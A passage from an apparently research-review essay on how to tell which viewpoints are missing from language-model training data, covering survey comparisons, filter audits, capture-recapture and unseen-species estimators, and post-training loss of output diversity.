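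*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) takes survey questions with a clear "for" and "against" and calculates the weighted share of a country's respondents who answer on the "for" side of the midpoint. To get a matching figure for a corpus, a researcher would find the documents that discuss the question and calculate the share that support the position.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran a similar check on 32 US Supreme Court cases. A survey had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided against the ban, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

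For the text, Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for keywords related to each case. The search for a case about lethal injection, for example, found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. A language model rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5, and the team converted the average into a number between 0 and 1. People also rated 80 documents, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's.

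An average rating can hide a missing position. The 206 documents would average 3 if all of them were lukewarm, or if half were strongly in favour and half strongly against. Counting the documents at each rating would avoid this. Gaps in the keyword search are harder to fix. Leaving out a random 20% of the documents made no significant difference to the results, but this doesn't show whether the search missed a whole kind of document. For example, it could miss someone who argues that no state may kill its prisoners, because they might never mention lethal injection or the name of the case.

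### The political content of training data

Random sampling avoids the need for keywords. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random documents from several corpora, leaving out code, mathematics and text in other languages. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" includes everything that isn't political. The results for three pretraining corpora were:

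| Corpus | Model trained on it | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The percentages are less certain than the sample sizes suggest. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral, so if the models mislabelled just 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. The models probably also missed some left-leaning documents, since on a test set of news articles they caught 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The direction of the imbalance is better supported, because Ceron and colleagues found the same imbalance in Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb when they counted articles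 by the known leaning of each news outlet instead of by the models' labels.

They also measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. For each policy, they subtracted the number of documents against it from the number in favour and divided the result by their total. The balance favoured the same side in every corpus, although its size varied. Two annotators who labelled 200 documents by hand agreed well on environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on financial policy (0.48).

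Categories such as left, right and neutral are too broad for finding rare viewpoints. A post saying that nobody should sell the first catch of the season would probably be classified as neutral. A corpus could be perfectly balanced between left and right and still lack thousands of positions.

### Why text and people don't match

If 90% of people hold one position and 10% hold another, but members of the minority write about the issue nine times as often, the text will be split evenly between the two positions. A corpus that matched the survey would underrepresent what the minority wrote, so a mismatch doesn't by itself mean that the developers lost any text.

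Some groups write much more of the web than others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator, and found that about three quarters belonged to organisations rather than individuals. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated where the pages of C4, a corpus built from one 2019 crawl, were hosted. For every 10,000 pages on servers in the United States, there were about 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some pages from these countries may be hosted on American servers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

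People also have little reason to defend in writing a belief that everyone around them shares, and they may describe a position only to attack it.

A survey is therefore most useful when the mismatch is extreme. If a third of a country's adults hold a position and a thorough search finds almost no text defending it, the position is missing from the data or very rare, even if we can't say exactly how common it should be. The survey also identifies the position. Because interviewers can reach people who never write anything online, a survey can reveal a structural zero, a position that is absent because none of its holders write online.

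But a survey can check only the positions on its questionnaire. The World Values Survey uses multiple-choice questions and keeps its categories broadly the same from wave to wave so that researchers can compare results. Someone from the fishing community could answer all of its questions without mentioning the first catch. An open-ended question would help little if the belief is rare. If one adult in 10,000 holds it, a random sample of 1,200 has only an 11% chance of including anyone who does.

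### What filters have removed

Researchers can directly measure what a filter removes, because the discarded text has already been collected. They need the unfiltered text, which Common Crawl provides, and a copy of the filter, which is often harder to get.

Dodge and colleagues examined the documents that a blocklist excluded from C4. The list was meant to remove offensive and sexual content, and it excluded any document containing a listed word. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. The excluded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. When the team grouped 100,000 excluded documents by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

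The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, according to dialect labels from a program trained on tweets. Among demographic terms, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents.

However, African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents left in C4. The 42% loss implies that its share before the blocklist was about 0.11%. Without the blocklist, C4 would have kept many more of these documents, but the dialect would still have been very rare. The program may also have failed to recognise the dialect in text that doesn't resemble tweets.

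Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters that score text for quality or for how clearly it is in English. For most of them, they checked whose pages would be removed if developers dropped the lowest-scoring 10%. A filter that treated every group alike would remove 10% of each group's pages. A copy of GPT-3's quality filter would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an English-language site if the site was from Eastern Asia rather than Northern Europe, partly because many pages from Eastern Asian sites mix languages.

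Most of these groups are occupations and regions, but a few are closer to viewpoints. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 16% of pages from self-described atheists and 42% from jewellery designers. Pages from self-described Christians, Catholics and missionaries had some of the highest scores on a common English filter. Pages that list products do worse under both the rules and the filter, so pages that explain beliefs in ordinary sentences may do fairly well. Some filters may therefore be less likely to remove a sermon than its lack of resemblance to a "helpful answer" would suggest.

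More recent audits show that some filters remove far more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured the share of mentions of named people, places and other entities that different filters removed. The C4 blocklist removed between 1% and 4.2%, while filters that compare documents with reference texts removed between 11.2% and 44.6%.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the C4 blocklist and three other filters for offensive content on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of all text about each group the blocklist would remove. The filters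 also disagreed. Among sentences mentioning Central Americans, the blocklist flagged 99.3%, a newer classifier from the Dolma project flagged 8.1%, and another classifier flagged 0.4%.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share for all filtered text could be quite different. The students marked 54 sentences as worth keeping because they expressed political viewpoints. The paper's example, an attack on the Democratic Party over immigration, had passed all four filters. Only the separate systems that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs had flagged it.

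### From lost text to lost positions

None of these audits counted how many positions disappeared. If a filter removes each statement independently with probability r, a position with k statements disappears with probability r^k. In the earlier example of 10,000 statements, 12 positions appeared once and 4 appeared twice. If a filter removed 42% of statements, as the C4 blocklist did with African American English, about six of these 16 positions would disappear on average. If it removed 6.2%, the average loss would be less than one position.

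Real filters don't remove statements independently of one another. If nobody can state a position without using a listed word, a blocklist removes every statement of it, however many there are, and so creates a structural zero. A researcher could identify these positions by comparing the data before and after filtering: read a sample of the removed text, list the positions in it, and search the finished corpus for each one. The search is needed because a position common in the removed text may still appear in the corpus in other words.

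### Comparing two overlapping lists

Interviews can supply positions that were never online. Suppose that interviews about one moral question yield 40 positions, a corpus contains 60, and 30 appear in both. The simple capture–recapture calculation used earlier for two people's lists of illnesses, known as the Lincoln–Petersen formula, then gives:

N = n1 × n2/m = 40 × 60/30 = 80

The corpus contains 30 of the 40 positions found in the interviews, or 75%. If it also contains 75% of all positions, then the 60 positions found in it imply a total of 80, so it lacks about 20. Ten of those appear in the interviews. The other ten or so appear in neither list, and the formula estimates how many there are without identifying them.

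In 1998, computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles used the same idea to compare six search engines, and estimated that the web had 320 million pages that an engine could index. HotBot, the largest, covered 34% of them and Lycos covered 3%, according to Physics World's *Researching the Web* (1998).

Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, reached a lower figure from November 1997 data. HotBot had indexed about 77 million pages, and it contained 39% of the pages they sampled from a rival search engine, AltaVista. If HotBot also had 39% of the whole web, the web had 77/0.39 ≈ 197 million pages, close to the 200 million that Bharat and Broder suggested.

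Both estimates assume that a page indexed by one engine is no more likely than other pages to be indexed by another. Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation* calls this "far from true". Bharat and Broder point out that two engines may start crawling from the same places, accept submissions from the same people, or give priority to the same kinds of links. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and since the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. Kishi, Ohmori and colleagues' *Statistical Analysis of Japanese Web Pages Using Search Engine Coverage* therefore presents its figure of 256 million Japanese pages in October 2000 as a lower bound.

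Interviews and corpora are likely to have the same problem, because a common position will tend to turn up in both. Suppose there are really 100 positions, 40 common and 60 rare. The interviews find 70% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones, and the corpus contains 90% and 40%. On average, the counts would be:

| Positions | Total | In interviews | In corpus | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
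| Common | 40 | 28 | 36 | 25.2 | 1.2 |
| Rare | 60 | 12 | 24 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A researcher who saw only the two lists would have the same counts of 40, 60 and 30 as before and would again estimate that 10 positions were in neither, when the true number is 30. Applying the formula separately to common and rare positions would give the right answer, but only if the researcher could tell them apart without relying on the lists.

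The number of positions in neither list also equals θ × 10 × 30/30, where 10 is the number found only in interviews, the first 30 is the number found only in the corpus, and the second 30 is the number found in both. The factor θ measures how strongly presence in one list is associated with presence in the other. It is 3 in the table and would be 1 if the lists were independent. If θ were one half, positions in one list would tend to be absent from the other, and only 5 positions would be in neither.

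The two lists give no information about θ. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* discusses the same method for counting deaths at work and cites earlier researchers who concluded that the method's assumptions cannot be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, so that the third can help show whether the first two are dependent.

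Even with three lists, the total still depends on an assumption about the positions that appear in none of them, which is the problem Link found with trapped animals. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) advises giving no estimate when no such assumption can be justified. For positions, a reasonable compromise might be to report a range, such as 10 to 30 for θ between 1 and 3.

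The overlap is also uncertain. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared official death records with a list of 1,086 deaths compiled from news reports. The researchers could not match 95 of these deaths to a death record, so they had to assume that officials had classified those 95 correctly as often as the rest. Positions are harder to match than deaths. The estimated number of positions in neither list would fall from 10 to about 6 if three more of the interview positions counted as matches, and rise to about 16 if three fewer did.

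### Which absences each comparison can find

| Comparison | Can it name a missing position? | Can it detect a structural zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Yes, if the questionnaire includes it | Yes, even if nobody has written the position down |
| Text before and after filtering | Yes, if someone reads the removed text | Only if a filter caused it |
| Interviews and corpus | Yes, if an interviewee mentions it; the formula only counts the rest | Yes, if an interviewee mentions it; the count may include others |

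The last entry depends on how likely the interviews are to find each position. If they were equally likely to find every position, the formula would give the right total on average, even if some positions could never enter the corpus. Suppose there are 100 positions, 20 of them never written down, and the corpus contains 60 of the other 80. Interviews that found half of all positions would yield 50, of which 30 would be in the corpus, so the formula would give 50 × 60/30 = 100. In practice, interviews find common positions much more easily than rare ones, so the formula's total will leave out many of the rarest.

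Choosing interviewees to find missing positions makes the count worse in a different way. Suppose interviewers visit only communities that write little online, and 15 of the 40 positions they hear are in the corpus. They can name 25 missing positions instead of 10. But the formula gives a total of 160 positions, with 75 in neither list. That could be far too many, because the interviewers picked people whose views were unlikely to be in the corpus.

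## Does a model's output show what its training data lacked?

Checking a corpus against surveys or interviews requires access to the corpus, and most leading developers keep theirs secret. Anyone can question a finished model, however, so researchers often study what models write and try to infer what was in the training data.

A view the model never expresses may still be in its training data. Asking about the view by name is not a reliable test, because the question introduces the view and the model can elaborate on it even if it was absent from the data. Even a view the model expresses unprompted may not have been in the data, since the model could have combined it from parts of other texts.

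### Survey questions for models

Early studies gave models opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of Americans to nine models. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups, scoring a perfect match as 1. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well than base models, which have only been pretrained. For very conservative Americans, the base model davinci scored 0.772 and the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661. Every model matched some groups poorly, including widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 and over.

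A poor match between a model's answers and a group's views is weak evidence that the training data lacked those views. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a tuned Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. That probability rose to 73.9% when the model was asked how someone from Russia would answer. The model had clearly already learned this view, but 73.9% was too high, since only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

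Newer models still give much more uniform answers than people do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol, answer eight policy questions as 640 invented Koreans. The models' answers differed from national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. On a housing question, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas took the same side, compared with 53% of real respondents. Yet when the personas debated each other, most gave reasons for both sides. From the survey answers alone, a reader could have concluded that the model had learned little about the other side's case.

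Models can also disagree in ways that their training data is unlikely to explain. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini predicted universal agreement that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted substantially more scepticism than people expressed. Scepticism about vaccines is easy to find online, so a gap in training data almost certainly isn't why GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. The simulation method may be part of the problem. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) suggests that when each simulated person picks one answer, they converge on the typical one, so adding up the picks suppresses minority opinions.

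A close match can also mislead. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked a tuned Olmo model to state percentages for each answer to World Values Survey questions. Mongolia had the second-closest match to the model among 66 countries and regions, although the model was trained on practically no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages both happen to be spread almost evenly over the options.

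Liu and colleagues also compared the percentages a model states for a group's opinions with the answer it would give as a member of that group. Across three models, the two methods produced different most likely answers on 37% of questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, and three came closer to a country's survey results when they predicted how someone there would answer than when they played the part of such a person. So a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a view should ask about the view in several ways.

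Refusals are also ambiguous. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for and found that most models were "unwilling or unable" to argue for authoritarian ones. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model is unwilling or unable, and that difference is crucial for judging what its training data lacked.

### Estimating what a model has not yet said

If one answer reveals little, a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times and apply an unseen species estimator to the results. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, did this with mathematical theorems. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems, 30,000 times over. They looked up every name in Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, threw out those they couldn't find, and merged names that led to the same page. They then used the smoothed Good–Toulmin method to predict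 how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

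GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. For human diseases, Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems it would contain. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, whereas the totals in the table are extrapolations to about a hundred times as many answers as were collected. That is far beyond the range of the guarantee described earlier, since the logarithm of 600,000, the number of answers, is only about 13.

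They also observed that the estimates stop growing once the method extrapolates by a factor of about 80. The formula would level off anyway, so this does not show that the model has run out of theorems. With the setting that suited most models, each singleton adds 7.6 theorems to the estimate at a factor of 80, 7.7 at 100 and never more than 8. The weights on the other counts level off too, and the formula becomes a higher-order version of the jackknife.

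The estimated totals also depend on how varied a model's answers are, which is a bigger problem for inferring anything about training data. It is hard to believe that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data contained less than a sixth as many theorems as that of Llama 3 3B, a small model. In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to name a use for language models. Mistral 7B gave 658 different answers and DeepSeek-V3 gave 17, which give estimated totals of 3,155 and 48. DeepSeek-V3 was probably just more repetitive. The estimate covers only what a model would say if people kept asking it the same thing, and anything that later training has stopped it from saying is a structural zero.

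Unlike viewpoints, theorems also have names and reference pages. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Good–Turing and Chao1 to less clearly defined model outputs, which it grouped by shared words. With broad groups, the Chao1 estimate was about 191 types for one task and 550 for another. With narrow groups, nearly every new output counted as a new type.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, work with much smaller samples. They ask a model the same question ten times and treat two answers as the same if each implies the other. If k is the number of different meanings among n answers, their starting formula for the total number of meanings is:

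k × n/(n − f1)

If ten answers contain four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is 4 × 10/8 = 5. The formula fails if every answer has a different meaning, so the method combines it with another estimate based on how strongly the answers imply each other.

The aim is to measure a model's uncertainty. On biomedical questions, correcting for unseen meanings reduced the mean squared error of an uncertainty measure from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The estimated number of meanings was also one of the better predictors of wrong answers.

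The formula would be a poor way to look for rare viewpoints. It divides the number of types seen by coverage, which is correct only if all types are equally common. For the earlier example of 10,000 statements and 60 positions, it gives a total of 60.07, whereas Chao1 gave a minimum of 78. A large number of meanings is also hard to interpret for moral questions, because a model that gives ten different answers may have learned ten views or may be guessing.

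### Facts that appear only once

A theorem about hallucinations is the closest anyone has come to using Good–Turing on training data itself. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat the facts in a training set as a sample from all the facts that people might write down. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is then the share of the sample made up of facts that appear only once.

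Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Good–Turing, about 20% of further statements would give birthdays that the data lacks. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true, so a calibrated model should give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. But it has no way to tell which of 365 dates is right for a given person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In general:

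rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small error terms

The argument holds only if plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber unseen truths and the model can't tell the two apart. It doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It defines a singleton as a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, not counting "I don't know" as an answer.

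*Innovation* (2026) points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, a perfectly calibrated model's rate of invented facts roughly equals the missing mass, so the rate could be used to estimate what the data lacked. But Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the relationship between these quantities varied a lot with the model's type, size and data. They could also reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated. Tuning on human feedback tends to make models less calibrated too, so a popular assistant's error rate is a poor guide to its missing mass.

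A further problem with applying the theorem to viewpoints is that a made-up opinion may be one that somebody holds, whereas a made-up birthday is almost always false. In the example with 10,000 statements, the missing mass is 0.12%, so a calibrated model that produced another 10,000 statements would express a position outside its data about 12 times. Nobody could tell from those 12 statements alone which positions people actually hold.

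### The pluralistic gap

Another approach is to compare what models and people write about the same thing. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) did this for Goodreads reviews of 100 books. They call the difference the pluralistic gap.

For each book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences, turned each sentence into an embedding, and let software group similar sentences into "aspects", such as complaints about how long an author takes to write. They then described each review by how many of its sentences fell under each aspect, and sorted the reviews into five groups, which they call perspectives. Finally, they checked how many of these aspects and perspectives appeared in reviews that models wrote. The models either received a plain request for a review or wrote as a series of invented people (personas):

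| Model | Aspects, plain prompt | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives, so small samples alone don't explain the gap. Personas nearly closed the gap in aspects for two of the models, but no model covered much more than half of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini 2.5 mentioned almost all the aspects that human reviewers mention but combined them in far fewer ways. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped less than personas except in the OLMo models.

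These perspectives are very broad because each book has only five. The software also discards sentences that don't resemble enough others, so a remark that only one reviewer made never becomes an aspect. The method can therefore show that models neglect less common combinations of opinions, but it can't detect the loss of the rarest ones.

Majer and colleagues also searched a web corpus used to train OLMo to check whether the models could have learned these perspectives. They estimated that it contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and they take this as confirmation that models were trained on enough reviews to reproduce their diversity. This is convincing for book reviews in general but less so for particular books. Only 77 of the 100 books appeared in the corpus, with 612 individual review pages between them, or about eight each. Summary pages would add some more reviews, but each book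 has over 1,500 on Goodreads. Some of the perspectives that the OLMo models left out for a book may therefore have been missing from their training data about it.

Other tests of this kind use different human texts. PluralEval, described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), extracts opinions from crowd discussions and checks which of them a model expresses. Like surveys, all such tests can only check for views that someone in the human sample expressed.

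### Telling absence from suppression

Later training can remove a view from a model's answers even if the view was common in pretraining. Researchers can test for this by comparing a tuned model with the base model it came from. Both learned from the same pretraining corpus, so if only the base model expresses a view, its absence from the tuned model's answers doesn't show that the corpus lacked it.

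*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs on 59 Pew questions about economics. When the models answered as individual people, the base models' answers were closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison. When the models estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer, the tuned ones were generally more accurate. For a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average error after tuning was 0.643 when it answered as individuals and 0.347 when it estimated percentages. Guessing an even split between the answers gives an error of 0.582. So the tuned model could estimate the spread of opinion fairly well, but the answers it gave as individuals didn't reflect that spread.

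Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through each stage of training for the smaller Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from imitating example answers | Change from learning preferred answers | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
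|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost the most diversity on tasks that test for a range of values, including 78% on a set of conversations about contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the narrowing to its training on example answers from just two other models. Letting it answer without reasoning first didn't restore the diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly finds that larger tuned models are less diverse than smaller tuned ones, although larger base models are no less diverse than smaller base models.

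Some of this lost diversity was just mistakes, which base models make more often. Karouzos and colleagues could separate mistakes from useful variety on tasks with right answers. On a test of following instructions, about 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, compared with 38% on a coding test. Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can say how much of the 78% was real disagreement and how much was rambling.

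These comparisons give good evidence that later training suppresses views, but they can't establish that a view is absent when neither model expresses it. If a base model would express a position once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including it. Leading developers also don't release the base versions of their best models.

A researcher needs to search the corpus to confirm that something is missing from it. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built a tool that can look up word sequences of any length in a training corpus, and used it on the Pythia models. For sequences longer than four words, the models' text was less novel than human writing, and larger models' text was less novel than smaller ones'. This kind of search can find a phrase in the corpus, but it will miss a view expressed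 in other words.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) search by meaning instead. They split the entire pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, into passages and compute an embedding for each. For any text a model writes, their system retrieves the 100 nearest passages and compares them with the text piece by piece. They divide the best match's score by the typical score for human writing from outside the corpus, so a result of 1 means the text is about as close to the training data as new human writing is.

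Tuned models' correct answers were generally further from the pretraining data than base models' answers. For example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model's answer that it isn't harmful scored 4.88, while the tuned model's warning that gum can block the digestive system scored 0.51. The system marked both as correct, although the reference answer says that gum passes through. Davydov and colleagues don't determine why tuning has this effect. The tuned models may have drawn on text from later training, which the search didn't cover.

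Tuning can make a model's answers less varied and move them away from the pretraining text. A tuned model's output is therefore a poor guide to its pretraining corpus, because it can leave out views that the corpus contains and include text unlike anything in it.

To look for missing viewpoints, a researcher could run this search in the other direction. They would take a position from a survey or interview, write it in several ways, and fetch the nearest passages in the corpus. Someone would then have to read the passages, because embeddings can place opposite opinions close together. Combined with answers from the base and tuned models, the results would suggest different explanations:

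| Found in the corpus? | Base model expresses it? | Tuned model expresses it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Later training suppressed it |
| Yes | No | No | It was too rare to learn, or the prompts didn't bring it out |
| No | No | No | It is absent from the corpus |
| No | No | Yes | Later training supplied it |
| No | Yes | Either | The model combined other views, or the search missed it |

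No published study seems to have done this for a list of value positions. Olmo 3 would be a natural place to start because its developers have released the corpus and the model at every stage of training. For models with secret corpora, only the developers could run all three checks.

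## Could such estimates guide data collection for alignment?

People collecting data to teach a model more viewpoints have to decide when to stop, which source to try next, and whether one collection is more varied than another. Estimates of what is missing could help with these decisions even when they are too rough to give a believable total. The first two decisions depend mainly on how often new positions turn up, and Good–Turing estimates that rate far more reliably than Chao1 estimates the total number of positions. But finding a new position helps only if the model then learns it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed.

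### When to stop

In the invented sample of 10,000 statements, finding the first nine of the 18 estimated unseen positions would take about 1,200 more statements each, and finding the other nine would take about 7,800 each. Minimum additional sampling, the method behind the estimates of lost manuscripts, estimates only how much more sampling it would take to find everything. A collector with a budget needs to know when finding the next position will cost more than it is worth. The per-position estimates can be used to work out the cost, but somebody has to decide how much finding another position is worth.

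Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, asked this about Cantus, a database of Gregorian chant. Its editors give every chant an identifying number, so it is clear which records belong to the same type. Each manuscript is a sampling unit, and a singleton is a chant found in only one manuscript:

| Type of service | Manuscripts | Chants found | Chants missing (at least) | Share found (at most) |
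|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine Office (daily prayers) | 241 | 25,805 | 20,661 | 56% |
| Mass | 114 | 2,268 | 999 | 69% |

Hajič and Moss then sorted the records by when cataloguers had added them. Between 1993 and 2020, about 5% of new records were chants not yet in the database, and this rate showed no sign of falling. They concluded that it was too early to stop cataloguing. Cataloguers had indexed only a few hundred of the roughly 30,000 surviving chant manuscripts.

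*The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for the same data that add up to about 12,000 singletons among 464,532 records. If cataloguers had chosen manuscripts at random, only about 2.6% of the latest records should have been new. The real rate was about twice that, perhaps because cataloguers kept moving on to places and periods they hadn't covered before. A stopping rule based on singletons would therefore have underestimated how much new material the next manuscript would add.

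Moss and colleagues also applied Chao1 to composers in RISM, an international catalogue of musical sources, and found a more serious problem:

| Libraries included | Composers found | Estimated total (at least) | Share found (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 20,778 | 32,989 | 63% |
| 100 largest | 34,090 | 53,561 | 64% |
| All 2,933 | 48,524 | 78,432 | 62% |

Someone who used only the ten largest libraries would estimate about 33,000 composers, fewer than the catalogue already contains. They would also think they had found up to 63% of composers, when the full data puts the figure at 26% or less. Small libraries hold works by composers whom the large ones lack, and Chao1 can't detect this from the large ones alone. A researcher who sampled only large, well-linked websites could make the same mistake about viewpoints. (Both music papers call this share "coverage", although it counts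 types, not items.)

Stopping data collection early can work when the sample represents the whole population. Moss and colleagues compared six editions of a set of Beethoven piano pieces and found 38,785 differences of 81 kinds. The Chao1 estimator gave a total of 85 kinds. Random samples of 10,000 differences gave an average estimate of 80, so about a quarter of the work would have been enough. But no single piece contained more than 54 kinds, so studying only one piece, however thoroughly, would have missed at least 27.

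### Where to collect next

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 web statements, with 12 positions that appear only once, and 500 interviews, with 25 such positions. For simplicity, assume each interview yields one position. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next web statement has a 12/10,000 = 0.12% chance of expressing a new position, and the next interview has a 25/500 = 5% chance. An interview is about 42 times as likely to reveal a new position, so it is the better choice if it costs less than 42 times as much as a web statement.

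This compares each source only with itself. If the researcher is building one collection from both sources, a position has to be new to both, so only singletons absent from the other source count. Suppose 15 of the 25 interview singletons also appear on the web, and 4 of the 12 web singletons also appear in interviews. The estimated rates are then 10/500 = 2% for interviews and 8/10,000 = 0.08% for web statements, so the next interview is 25 times as likely as the next web statement to add a new position.

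Raghunathan, Valiant and Zou (2017), in *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations*, extended the Good–Toulmin formula to larger batches from any number of sources. With two sources, let f(i, j) be the number of types seen i times in the first and j times in the second, and let the new batches be t1 and t2 times as large as the old ones. Then:

expected new types = t1 × f(1,0) + t2 × f(0,1) − t1² × f(2,0) − t2² × f(0,2) − t1 × t2 × f(1,1) + …

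The f(1,1) term prevents a type from being counted twice if it would appear in both new batches. With a smoothed version of the formula, the guaranteed bound on the error doesn't grow with the number of sources. The limits of the one-source version still apply.

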